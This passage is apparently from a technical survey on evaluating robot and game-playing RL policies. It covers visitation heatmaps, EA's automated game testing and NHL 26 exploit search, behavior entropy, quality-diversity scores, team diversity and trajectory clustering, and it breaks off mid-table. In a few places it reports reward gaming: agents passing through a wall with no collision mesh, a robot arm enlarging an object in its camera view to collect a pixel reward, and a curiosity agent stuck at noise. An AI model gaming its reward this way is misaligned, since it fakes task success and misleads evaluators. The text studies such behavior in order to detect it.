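*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2020) describes early work at the game company Electronic Arts (EA). Studios often test levels with scripted agents that follow a navigation mesh, a prepared map of the surfaces characters can walk on. In one test level, a wall lacked its collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops characters from passing through. The scripted agent followed its prepared route and missed the shortcut through the wall. An agent trained by reinforcement learning spread out evenly over the level early in training, then learned to walk through the wall on its way to the goals.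 These trips would have counted as successes in a success rate, but a heatmap of the agent's positions showed that its route passed through the wall.

Bergdahl and colleagues also made a map of only the positions where episodes ended. In a level with five spots where players get stuck, these positions clustered at all five. A map of every step would have mixed them with the rest of the agents' movements.

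Testers often summarize a map by its coverage, the share of reachable places that agents visited at least once. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents to maximize coverage in a level measuring 500 m by 500 m. A position counted as new if it was more than 5 m from every earlier one. The reward for visiting a place was highest when it was new and fell to zero after 500 visits. In about 24 hours, the agents reached 90% of an estimated 25,000 points, while agents that moved at random reached only the easily accessible areas.

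The agents found faults the researchers had planted and some they had not. One was a gap between two objects where agents got stuck until the physics engine threw them into the sky and out of the level. Another was a sloping corner that let agents climb to a platform without taking the elevator. The researchers found that route by linking the visited points into a graph and searching for the path between two of them. They needed the graph because the points alone don't show how an agent got from one to another.

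This coverage describes what is possible in a level, not what any particular agent tends to do. Gordillo and colleagues collected their data while the policy was still changing and restarted agents more often in rarely visited places, so the resulting frequencies don't describe any one policy. An evaluator can use such a search to discover that a robot can get behind a safety barrier, but has to run the finished policy to learn how often it does.

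High coverage doesn't guarantee that testers find the bugs, since an agent can visit a room without triggering the fault there. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) reports that better map coverage went with more frequent bug discovery. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes Wuji, a system that balances exploration with progress through the game and found three new bugs, which the developers confirmed. Because earlier work had focused largely on the states agents reach, *CA2* (2026) gives test agents information about the call stack, the chain of functions the game's code is running at that moment.

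### The NHL 26 case study

EA has also used maps to search for several exploits, one after another. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained agents to control a single forward against the goalie, using some of the inputs on a human player's controller. The agents could act only once every five frames, so that people could copy any exploits the agents found.

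The researchers first ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds. Nine of the agents learned a snap shot from the left side of the goal and 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. When the researchers plotted the agents' average shot positions, they found only these two strategies.

Their method, RAID, trains agents one after another and stops rewarding strategies that an earlier agent has found. After training each agent, the researchers had it score 100 goals and recorded its average shot position and most common type of shot. Later agents got no reward for goals scored with the same type of shot from within 2 meters of that position. EA's developers helped choose this rule, and a tester with no knowledge of reinforcement learning can change it.

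One run of RAID trained 30 agents in 48 hours and another trained ten in 14 hours. In the longer run, the researchers discarded 11 agents with goal rates below 10%, which left 19 strategies. Only three of these came from the last 11 agents trained, which suggests the search was running out of strong strategies.

Six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had found in hours of manual testing and that were still present in this older version of the game. This shows that the method can find real exploits, but calculating its detection rate would also require the number of known exploits it missed. Human experts still have to decide which strategies are exploits and which are legitimate ways to score.

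Some of the agents' behavior didn't fit the way the researchers recorded it. A few agents learned to score without shooting, which the software didn't log at first because it recorded positions only when an agent shot. Another agent shot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots were more than 2 meters from its average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for copying those shots. Fuchs and colleagues also describe a more extreme hypothetical case, in which an agent shoots from two places more than 4 meters apart and its average position is a spot from which it never shoots.

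They also drew the paths leading to the shots, with ten runs for each of several agents. Two agents shot from almost the same position but skated to it from opposite sides, one for a backhand and the other for a snapshot. A map of shot positions alone would not have shown this difference.

### What maps leave out

A map doesn't show the order in which an agent visits places. A kitchen robot might handle raw chicken, rinse its gripper at the sink and then prepare a salad. If it went to the sink last instead, it could spend the same time in each place and produce an identical map, but the salad would be unsafe to eat.

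Arrows can restore some of this information. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) mapped where an agent went in a maze at six stages of training and added arrows for its average heading in each place (*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*). The arrows work well where the agent always travels in the same direction, but in a corridor that it uses equally in both directions, the headings cancel out.

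A map also doesn't explain why an agent was somewhere. A bright spot could be a place where the agent is working, waiting or stuck. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) discusses how an agent trained with rewards for reaching situations it predicts badly can get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, because the noise never becomes predictable. On a map, this would look much like deep interest in one corner of the room.

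Because pooling episodes hides rare events, as the color-scale example showed, Gordillo and colleagues also kept some complete trajectories. Storing all of them would have been impractical, so their software saved a trajectory only if it crossed the edge of a region that the designers had marked, and did so at a point unlike earlier crossing points. This captured the path of the agent that flew into the sky. The approach works well for places that an evaluator already knows should be off limits, but it can't detect a rare event in an ordinary part of the map.

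Pooling can also make specialists look like generalists. Suppose one security robot patrols only the east wing of a building and another patrols only the west wing. Their combined map can be identical to that of two robots that each patrol both wings on every shift. The difference matters when one robot breaks down, because the remaining specialist leaves the other wing unguarded.

A single policy can have the same problem if it picks a wing at the start of each shift. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) defines such mixtures, in which an agent randomly picks one of several policies and then follows it. A mixture's pooled map is the weighted average of its members' maps. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) distinguishes the places an agent visits on average over many runs from those it visits within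 a single run. It proves that a policy without memory generally can't spread its visits within a single run as well as one with memory. An evaluator can check for specialists by calculating coverage for each episode before averaging. In the example, a specialist covers 50% of the building per shift and a generalist covers 100%.

Coverage also depends on the size of the grid cells, so coverage figures are comparable only if the grids match. A robot that crosses a square room along the diagonal visits 10 of the 100 cells in a 10-by-10 grid, or 10%. The same path covers 20% of the cells in a 5-by-5 grid and 50% in a 2-by-2 grid.

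Large bins also hide small but important differences in position. With cells half a meter wide, a robot that passes 10 cm from a shelf and one that scrapes along it can produce the same map. Small bins avoid this but need more data. Gordillo and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in training, since a smaller distance threshold gave them more points to track and a larger one made rewards too rare. They chose 5 meters by experiment, which was sensible for exploring a large level but is about three times the height of their character.

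### Maps for robot arms

For a robot arm on a fixed base, researchers map the position of the end-effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) maps these positions for simulated arms one third of the way through training, two thirds of the way through, and at the end.

Mao and colleagues compared four training methods. With ordinary rewards for completing the task, the gripper stayed mostly near its starting position. Adding a reward for novelty spread its positions fairly evenly. Another method rewarded the agent for each pixel the target object filled in the robot's wrist-camera image, and its gripper stayed close to the object. With their own method, CDE, the gripper first explored around both the starting position and the object, then concentrated around the object as the agent learned the task.

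Mao and colleagues concluded that the agent with the pixel reward was enlarging the object in its camera view rather than handling it effectively. The reward makes this unintended strategy plausible. But they interpreted a bright region around the object as a fault in this agent and as a sign of successful interaction in CDE, so the position map alone isn't enough to distinguish the strategy from successful interaction. Recording the object's size in the image and whether the gripper touched it would test the explanation directly.

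The gripper moves in three dimensions, so an end-effector map drawn from above shows the same point whether the gripper is touching the table or 30 cm over it. Adding a side view helps. Dividing the space into small cubes keeps all three dimensions, but a workspace one meter across has 8,000 cubes with 5 cm sides, compared with 400 squares on a flat map. The cube map therefore needs 20 times as much data for the same precision, by the sampling bound given earlier.

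A map of gripper positions also leaves out the rest of the arm. A robot can move its gripper neatly to a cup while its elbow knocks over a bottle. For a manipulation task, the evaluator also needs the positions of the elbow, forearm and objects, the contact forces, and how far the gripper is open.

### Whether published readings go beyond the picture

A map can support claims about position, but researchers often use one to support claims about skill. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) contains both kinds of claim. It uses heatmaps of agents' movements throughout training to compare methods for training teams in simulated battles. In one scenario, agents have to pass through a narrow gap to reach their enemies. The maps show agents trained with the older methods crowded at the entrance and agents trained with the new method spread out on the far side. The maps are good evidence for this claim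 because it is about position.

In another scenario, the paper takes wider coverage as a sign that the agents use the terrain for "superior micro-tactics", meaning better fine control of units in a fight. But units that flee or wander would also cover a wide area. The map includes all of training, so some of the spread may come from early exploration that the final policy no longer does.

*Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) maps the pooled visits of several agents over 100 episodes and interprets the result as showing "environmental awareness". It also takes the map's soft gradients as evidence that the agents sweep the space efficiently. But pooling many episodes tends to smooth any map, and agents that move at random can produce soft gradients too. A map of random agents in the same space would be a useful comparison, and the time agents take to cover the space would be a direct measure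 of efficiency.

Sometimes other figures in the same paper complicate the reading of a map. Xu and Verbrugge (2025), in *Generic Guard AI in Stealth Game with Composite Potential Fields*, compared ways of controlling guards who search for an intruder. They mapped the guards' visits in one level on a 26 by 21 grid. From the map, they concluded that "Staleness" guards, which head for the places left unvisited longest, keep to a few main corridors and neglect side passages. They also wrote that guards moving at random did better in this respect.

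Their coverage figures suggest otherwise. Averaged over five levels, the Staleness guards visited 94% of the grid in a one-minute trial, the same as guards using Xu and Verbrugge's new method, while the random guards visited about 61%. The mapped level could be an exception to the average. The guards could also have visited nearly every cell once and still spent most of their time in the corridors, but then "neglect" would be the wrong word. The two leading methods differed more clearly in how often guards doubled back, which a visitation map doesn't show. Guards did so about nine times per trial with Staleness and three with the new method.

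Lin and colleagues more cautiously reported that, from the fifth stage of training onward, their maze agent tended to go to the bottom right corner first and then to the nearby goal, wherever it had started. The map and its arrows support that description. Lin and colleagues added that the agent "appears" to seek out landmarks, but it could also be that the walls funnel it into the corner on its way to the goal. Changing how the corner looks while leaving the walls in place would help distinguish these explanations.

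## Measures of how varied behavior is

A visitation map leaves a lot to interpretation. Researchers can instead label each rollout by how the agent did the task, then calculate how evenly the rollouts are spread across the labels. This gives a single number, but it depends on which differences the researchers chose to label.

### Behavior descriptors

A behavior descriptor is a label or short vector that records which of several approaches an agent took to a task in a rollout. For a robot that has to move two boxes, the descriptor could be which box it pushes first. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot's pattern of foot contact with the ground.

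People choose the descriptor, usually before they test anything. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, did so for D3IL, a benchmark of simulated tasks for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. For each task, they listed the behaviors that count as different:

| Task | What the arm has to do | Listed behaviors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding | Reach a finish line without hitting any of six obstacles | 24 routes |
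| Aligning | Push a hollow box to a target position and angle | 2 (from inside the box or from outside) |
| Pushing | Push two blocks into two target zones | 4 sequences |
| Sorting | Push up to six red and blue blocks into boxes of the same color | 20 orders with six blocks |
| Stacking | Stack three blocks | 6 orders |

The dataset contains about the same number of demonstrations of each behavior, such as 500 of each on Aligning. A policy that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would therefore use all the listed behaviors about equally often.

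Differences outside the list don't affect the score. On the Aligning task, a robot that eases the box into place from outside gets the same label as one that rams it into place from outside. An unintended, unlisted strategy has no label, so evaluators have to force it into an existing category or drop it. They can guard against this with little effort by adding an "other" category and watching the rollouts that end up there.

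### Behavior entropy

Jia and colleagues measure diversity with behavior entropy:

$$H_{\text{behavior}}=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log_B p_b.$$

Here $B$ is the number of listed behaviors and $p_b$ is the share of rollouts in which the policy used behavior $b$. The score is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it uses every listed behavior equally often. With two behaviors, an 80–20 split scores 0.72 and a 99–1 split scores 0.08.

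Scores aren't directly comparable between tasks whose lists differ in length. A robot that alternates evenly between two routes scores 1 if the list has two routes and 0.22 if it has 24. Raising the list length $B$ to the power of the score gives the number of equally common behaviors that would produce that score, which is two in both cases.

Behavior entropy also mixes variation from the policy with variation from the starting position. Suppose the box on Aligning starts at position A in half of the rollouts and at position B in the other half. Suppose also that the policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, and that it pushes from inside when the box starts at A and from outside when it starts at B. The split over all rollouts is 50–50, so the behavior entropy is 1, even though the policy always pushes from the same side for a given starting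 position.

Jia and colleagues therefore also define a conditional behavior entropy, which is the average of the entropies for each start:

$$H_{\text{conditional}}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_{b,s}\log_B p_{b,s}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of starting states that the evaluator tests and $p_{b,s}$ is the share of rollouts from start $s$ that used behavior $b$. The two measures together distinguish three policies:

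| Policy | From start A | From start B | Behavior entropy | Conditional behavior entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start decides | Always inside | Always outside | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip | Inside half the time | Inside half the time | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed habit | Always inside | Always inside | 0 | 0 |

The conditional score can't exceed the overall one, and the gap between them measures how much the start determines the behavior. When the gap is large, testing from too few starts can miss some behaviors. For example, an evaluator who always put the box at A would never see the first policy push from outside.

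### What D3IL found

Jia and colleagues trained 11 kinds of policy and averaged each result over six random seeds. These are some of their results on Aligning, for policies that received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images:

| Policy | Success rate | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BC-GPT | 0.833 | 0.0 |
| DDPM-GPT | 0.839 | 0.664 |
| DDPM-ACT | 0.849 | 0.749 |
| VAE-ACT | 0.891 | 0.025 |

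BC-GPT and DDPM-GPT use the same kind of network, but BC-GPT is deterministic, while DDPM-GPT uses diffusion, generating each action by refining random noise. Their success rates differ by less than one percentage point. From a given start, BC-GPT always pushed the box the same way, while DDPM-GPT often pushed it different ways. VAE-ACT had the highest success rate of all 11 methods and hardly varied its behavior.

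The published results don't specify which of the two entropies they report. The zeros suggest the conditional one, because a deterministic policy tested from 60 starts would probably have pushed from inside on some and from outside on others. If so, DDPM-GPT's 0.664 is an average over the starts. The policy might split 83–17 from every start, or split evenly from two thirds of them and never vary from the rest.

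A success rate can also hide variation between training runs. On Avoiding, BC-GPT had a success rate of 0.833, with a standard deviation of 0.408 across six seeds. The arm always starts in the same place on this task, so a deterministic policy should either always succeed or always fail. Both figures are exactly what would result if five of the six trained policies always succeeded and one always failed. DDPM-GPT had a success rate of 0.927 on the same task, with an entropy of 0.898, equivalent to about 17 equally common routes.

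The way a policy controls the robot also affects how varied its behavior is. BESO, another diffusion policy, had an entropy of 0.711 on Aligning when it controlled the gripper's velocity and 0.071 when it controlled the gripper's position.

Entropy scores also depend on whether they include failed rollouts. DDPM-ACT varied a lot on most tasks, but on sorting six blocks its success rate and entropy were both 0. This suggests the calculation included only completed rollouts. If so, the zero entropy resulted from failure rather than consistent behavior. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) instead labels every rollout by the behavior the robot attempted, whether or not it succeeded. This is better for safety because a robot can do damage in a failed attempt.

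### Repeated runs from an identical start

Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, applied the same idea to a current VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which generates each batch of movements in five refinement steps. Their faster version draws the movements directly from a Gaussian distribution. On 50 RoboCasa365 tasks, the original succeeded in 58.24% of episodes and the faster version in 57.64%.

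To see whether the faster version had kept the original's variety, the researchers picked six kitchen scenes and ran each policy 32 times per scene. Every run in a scene began with the same saved images, robot state and instruction. They recorded the order in which objects moved, counting an object as moved once it had been more than 5 cm from its starting place for three consecutive steps. They included failed runs and calculated entropy in bits, so an even choice between two objects scores 1.

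The faster version varied less in which object it moved first, with an average entropy of 0.200 bits against 0.365 for the original. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. For the full order of movements, the faster version averaged 0.824 bits and the original 0.925, a difference that could be due to chance. The two policies had nearly the same success rate on the benchmark, but at least one part of their behavior differed.

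Entropy does not show which choice is more common. In one dishwasher scene from these averages, the original moved a cup first in 19 runs and a bowl first in 13, while the faster version moved the cup first in 15 and the bowl first in 17. The entropies are almost the same, at 0.97 and 1.00 bits, but the more common first move changed from the cup to the bowl. That change could matter a great deal if the bowl were fragile and the cup were in its way.

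Saied and colleagues found the six scenes during an exploratory search, so the results don't show how common such variety is across the benchmark. Only 25 of the 384 runs succeeded, so the entropies mostly describe failures.

Some researchers instead measure variety in single actions. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) samples many actions from a policy in the same state and estimates entropy from the distances between neighboring samples. This needs no list of behaviors, but it doesn't measure how much whole rollouts vary. Saied and colleagues constructed an example in which every action comes from a single Gaussian, yet 128 rollouts split into two routes around an obstacle because small deviations near the start grow into different paths. Conversely, a robot whose hand trembles has varied actions but may always take the same route.

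### Entropy from too few rollouts

Entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. Suppose a policy chooses between two behaviors by a fair coin flip, so its true entropy is 1. With eight rollouts per start, the number D3IL used on Aligning, the measured entropy averages 0.90, because eight coin flips usually don't split evenly. With 20 behaviors and 20 rollouts, the D3IL setting for sorting six blocks, the measured entropy would average only 0.82 for a policy that uses every behavior equally often.

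Testing more starts doesn't fix this, because each start has the same shortfall. A common correction adds $(m-1)/(2N\ln B)$ to the score, where $m$ is the number of behaviors that appeared and $N$ is the number of rollouts. It raises the first average to 0.99 but the second only to about 0.91. Running more rollouts per start works better, and policies with different numbers of rollouts shouldn't be ranked against each other.

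*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* uses a different measure, the total variation distance between the observed shares and an even split, with 15 to 50 rollouts for each trained policy. Like the previous measure, it tends to make a varied policy look less varied than it is. For a policy that splits evenly between two behaviors, the true distance is 0, but the measured distance averages 0.10 with 15 rollouts and 0.06 with 50.

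Saied and colleagues warn that a measured entropy of zero doesn't rule out rare alternatives. In one lunch-packing scene, the original policy moved a piece of chicken first in 2 of 32 runs and the faster version never did. A policy that did so 6% of the time would have a 13% chance of never doing it in 32 runs, so this result is weak evidence that the faster version had stopped doing it altogether.

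### Coverage and quality-diversity scores

Evolutionary robotics has its own measures of diversity, which it developed for searching rather than for testing. Novelty search, an early method, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike those found before. A typical novelty score is the average distance to the candidate's nearest neighbors in descriptor space,

$$\text{novelty}(b)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(b,b_i).$$

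If the descriptor is a walking robot's final position, and the three nearest earlier robots ended up 1, 2 and 3 meters away, the novelty is 2 meters.

MAP-Elites, the best-known later method, also takes performance into account. As *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes, the user chooses a few dimensions of behavior and divides them into a grid of cells. The algorithm then repeatedly picks stored solutions, alters them at random, and runs the altered versions to measure their behavior and fitness (how well they do the task). It stores each new solution if its cell is empty or if it has higher fitness than the one already there.

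Researchers summarize the resulting archive with its coverage, the share of cells that contain a solution, and its quality-diversity (QD) score, the total fitness of all the stored solutions:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{N_{\text{filled}}}{N_{\text{cells}}},\qquad \text{QD-score}=\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\text{filled}}}f_i.$$

Suppose a grid has four cells. One archive fills three of them with gaits of fitness 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and another fills two with gaits of fitness 1.0 and 0.8. The first has 75% coverage and the second has 50%, but both have a QD-score of 1.8.

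The QD-score also depends on where the fitness scale starts. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that rescales fitness so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Rescaling with the lowest and highest values across both archives gives the first a score of 1.0 and the second 1.67, so they no longer tie and the less diverse archive scores higher.

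These scores describe which behaviors are possible across a collection of policies, while behavior entropy describes how often a single policy uses each behavior. An evaluator can apply coverage to a single policy by counting the listed behaviors it uses at least once. But a policy that takes one route in 95% of rollouts and four others in the remaining 5% would have the same coverage as one that takes all five equally often.

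### Diversity within a robot team

In a team, robots can also differ from each other. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sorted the robots in a team into groups that behave alike and defined the simple social entropy as

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of robots in group $i$. A team with three robots of one kind and one of another has an entropy of 0.811 bits, and a team of identical robots has an entropy of 0. This is a property of the team, not of any one policy. If one robot always turns left and another always turns right, the team's social entropy is 1 bit, but each robot's own behavior entropy is 0.

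Balch pointed out that simple social entropy ignores how different the groups are. His hierarchic version corrects this by grouping the robots at every possible level of strictness. In the notation of Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, it is

$$\text{HSE}=\int_0^\infty E(l)\,dl,$$

where $E(l)$ is the simple entropy when robots that differ by at most $l$ share a group.

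If two robots differ from each other by 0.1 and from a third by 1, the entropy depends on the level of difference allowed within a group. Below 0.1, each robot is its own group and the entropy is 1.585 bits. From 0.1 to 1, the two similar robots share a group and the entropy is 0.918 bits. Above 1, all three share a group and the entropy is zero. Weighting each entropy by the width of its range gives a total of $0.1\times1.585+0.9\times0.918=0.985$. If the third robot differed by 2 instead, the total would rise to 1.90, while the simple entropy of the two groups would stay at 0.918.

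Bettini and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative to hierarchic social entropy, called system neural diversity, which is the average difference in behavior between pairs of robots. The two measures can rank teams differently. In a simulation with two goals, where half of each team headed for each goal, they increased the team from two robots to eight. System neural diversity fell from 1.49 to 0.81 because a larger share of pairs behaved alike, but hierarchic social entropy rose from 1.49 to 1.91. The choice of measure therefore depends on whether extra robots that copy an existing role should count as less diversity.

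Another of their experiments shows why a difference that doesn't affect the reward can still matter. Two robots joined by a bar with an off-center weight had to pass through a gap. A pair that shared one policy and a pair with separate policies both reached the maximum reward, although the second pair had the higher diversity score. When the researchers added noise to the robots' observations, the pair with separate policies lost less reward, which could not have been predicted from the rewards under normal conditions. This doesn't prove that diversity caused the robustness, because the pairs also differed in how they learned.

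More diversity isn't always better. Balch reported that teams of identical robots did better than diverse ones on some tasks. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026), which applies his measure to groups of language models, repeats this caution.

### Diversity of demonstrations

Many recent papers on "diversity" measure the variety of the demonstrations that a robot learns from. Varied demonstrations do not always produce a varied policy. D3IL's demonstrations were balanced by design, but BC-GPT still had an entropy of zero after training on them.

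Policies may show little variety partly because a dataset usually pairs each exact observation with only one way of acting, as *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) explains. A policy that memorizes those pairs will tend to do one thing in each situation. The data may also contain less variety than researchers assume. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) estimated that in most simulated benchmarks, nearby states almost always lead to one kind of action. In the paper's own dataset, a robot could grasp a tissue in two ways, and a policy that averaged the two never succeeded.

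Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, developed a measure that needs no labels. They calculate the similarity of every pair of demonstrations with a signature kernel, which compares the shapes of whole trajectories regardless of speed. If $K$ is the table of similarities among $n$ demonstrations and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the entropy is

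$$H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i.$$

For two demonstrations with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Identical demonstrations have an entropy of 0, completely dissimilar ones have an entropy of 0.69, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.56. The exponentials of these entropies are the effective numbers of demonstrations, which are 1, 2 and 1.75 respectively.

Across several simulated tasks, datasets with higher entropy went with higher success, with correlations between 0.74 and 1.00. But the datasets also varied in size, and entropy rises as demonstrations are added, so some of the correlation may reflect more data. Comparisons between datasets of equal size are fairer, and their results were mixed. Choosing demonstrations for high entropy clearly beat choosing them at random on a task of moving a can. On a harder task with two arms, it was no better or slightly worse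 when there were few demonstrations.

The measure needs no labels, but it can miss some kinds of variation. Sirigiri and colleagues recorded demonstrations of a drawer-opening task under five kinds of lighting, and their measure didn't distinguish between the lighting conditions, probably because the image features it used don't capture overall brightness.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, looked only at the shape of the gripper's path. They reduce each path to 50 points, align it with the target and rescale it to a standard length, then find the independent ways in which the paths vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th of these and $p_j$ is its share of the total, geometric entropy is

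$$H_G=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j+\ln\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j\Big).$$

The first term of $H_G$ measures how many ways the paths vary, and the second measures how much they vary. A higher value of one term can offset a lower value of the other. For example, paths that vary in two ways, with a variance of 0.5 in each, have the same $H_G$ (0.69) as paths that vary in one way with a variance of 2.

Luo and colleagues generated demonstrations with controlled amounts of detour and trained policies on them. For policies trained from scratch in simulation, success rose with geometric entropy ($H_G$) at first and then fell. Their explanation is that a robot trained on paths that are too similar cannot recover from small deviations, while one trained on paths that are too different learns conflicting ways of approaching the same object. On a physical robot that stacked cubes, success peaked at an $H_G$ of about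 3.3.

However, success fell as variety increased, without rising first, when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the VLA π0.5 or gave the physical robot an easier task, such as opening a drawer. They argue that skilled policies need less variety, so the peak lies below the range they tested. That is plausible, and the peak did move toward less variety as they added more data in simulation. But a curve that only falls would also fit the simpler view that more variety always hurts these policies.

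An evaluator could apply either formula to a policy's own rollouts. Geometric entropy would miss a lot that matters for safety, because it removes differences in speed and leaves out the phases in which the gripper grasps or inserts something.

### What diversity implies about side effects

Entropy stays the same when two behaviors swap frequencies, so it doesn't measure which one is harmful. In the earlier vase example, a policy that always takes the empty corridor and one that always takes the vase corridor both have an entropy of 0, though only the second breaks the vase. Policy Q, which takes each corridor half the time, has an entropy of 1 but does less damage than the policy that always takes the vase corridor.

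Rare damage hardly affects the score either. If a robot knocks something over in 1% of rollouts and the descriptor records whether it did, the entropy is 0.08. Using the left and right arms equally often is harmless but would give an entropy of 1.

Low diversity makes a policy easier to inspect. If a robot does the same thing every time from a given start, watching a few rollouts shows whether that behavior is safe there. This benefit disappears if the descriptor is too coarse, because rollouts with the same label can still differ in force, speed or what the robot's elbow hits. It also doesn't extend to untested starts.

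A policy may have several safe ways to do a task, so high diversity isn't evidence of recklessness. None of the diversity studies above tested whether more varied policies disturb more objects. But more varied policies do need more testing, because evaluators have to check each behavior separately for side effects. If a policy used all 24 routes on the Avoiding task equally often, 50 rollouts would include about two per route. A route that caused damage a third of the time would have a 44% chance of causing none in two rollouts.

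## Grouping trajectories into strategies

Behavior entropy requires a list of behaviors written in advance. Clustering instead groups trajectories by similarity, and people then work out what each group has in common. It can reveal a strategy that nobody listed. But the groups depend on how the evaluator represents trajectories, measures the distance between them, forms the groups and chooses their number.

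### Representing a trajectory

The simplest representation is the raw state, such as joint angles and object positions, at every time step. A ten-second rollout with 20 steps per second and 30 numbers per step contains 6,000 numbers, and most of them have little to do with the robot's strategy.

Evaluators can instead calculate a few features that they expect to matter. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026), a method for choosing which demonstrations to give a robot, describes each failed rollout by six numbers from the moment the failure began. Four give the object's position and orientation, one gives its distance from the gripper, and one gives how far through the episode the failure started. The method encodes orientation by its sine and cosine, because −180 and +180 degrees are the same orientation but are far apart as numbers. It also standardizes all six numbers so that a change of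 units can't make one outweigh the rest.

Grouping trajectories by features makes the groups easier to interpret but limits what they can reveal. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) clusters features of how its agents move, which suits a study of movement patterns. Those features are not designed to show, for example, whether a robot's elbow hit a bottle.

A third option is to group trajectories by the policy's internal activations, the numbers its network computes between observation and action. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with joint readings and general-purpose image features on three real-robot tasks. It measured how well group boundaries matched the moments when the gripper opened or closed. Activations gave the best match, though their boundaries still usually missed these moments. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, activations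 averaged 0.226, joint readings 0.132 and image features 0.113.

Activations also reflect only what the network responds to. If a policy's network does not respond to a glass on the counter, its activations may be almost the same whether the glass stays upright or falls over.

### Distances between two trajectories

The distances introduced earlier compare probability distributions. Clustering usually needs a distance between two individual trajectories, which often differ in length.

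Dynamic time warping (DTW) handles different lengths by stretching time. Let one trajectory have states $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the other $y_1,\dots,y_m$, and let $d(x_i,y_j)$ be the distance between two states. The cost of the best alignment of the first $i$ states of one with the first $j$ states of the other is

$$D(i,j)=d(x_i,y_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\},$$

starting from $D(0,0)=0$, with all other values at the edges infinite. The DTW distance is $D(n,m)$. The three options in the formula advance one trajectory, the other, or both.

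Suppose one gripper moves through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm, one per step, and another makes the same movement at half the speed, through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 cm. Comparing the first four steps one by one gives a total difference of 4 cm, but the DTW distance is 0 because every position has an exact match. This is useful for recognizing one strategy at different speeds, but it is a problem when speed matters. Unless the states include velocity, a robot that sets a glass down gently and one that slams it down along the same path are also at distance 0.

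Edit distance compares sequences of separate actions or events. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Take the earlier kitchen robot, which should handle the chicken, rinse its gripper and then make the salad:

| Sequence | Edits from "chicken, rinse, salad" | Edit distance | Divided by the longer length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
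| Chicken, rinse, salad, wipe | Insert "wipe" | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chicken, salad | Delete "rinse" | 1 | 0.33 |
| Chicken, salad, rinse | Delete "rinse" and insert it at the end | 2 | 0.67 |

Edit distance detects the change of order in the last row, which a visitation map would miss. But it counts a harmless extra wipe the same as a missing rinse. An evaluator also has to convert a robot arm's continuous motion into events first, for example by recording when each object moved.

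### Forming the groups

The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, requires choosing the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ centers and assigns each trajectory to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The trajectories must be in a form that can be averaged, usually vectors of equal length. Even then, the averages can be misleading. For example, averaging a path to the left of a pillar with a path to the right of it can produce a path through the pillar.

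Hierarchical clustering starts with every trajectory in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one remains. The evaluator then chooses a distance threshold and undoes every merge above it. The algorithm needs only the distances between trajectories, so it works with DTW and edit distance. The evaluator doesn't have to set the number of groups in advance, but the threshold determines how many there are.

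He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, tried three thresholds on simulated control tasks. They trained a challenger on logs of the original agent's behavior and searched for starting states from which the challenger earned more reward. They then clustered the original agent's trajectories from those states, using DTW and hierarchical clustering. In MountainCar, a weak car has to climb out of a valley. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker2D a two-legged one. The thresholds are shares of the largest merge distance, and the results are averages over five runs:

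| | MountainCar | Hopper | Walker2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting states found | 3,752 | 1,739 | 1,543 |
| Groups at threshold 0.10 | 4.2 | 1,030 | 1,506 |
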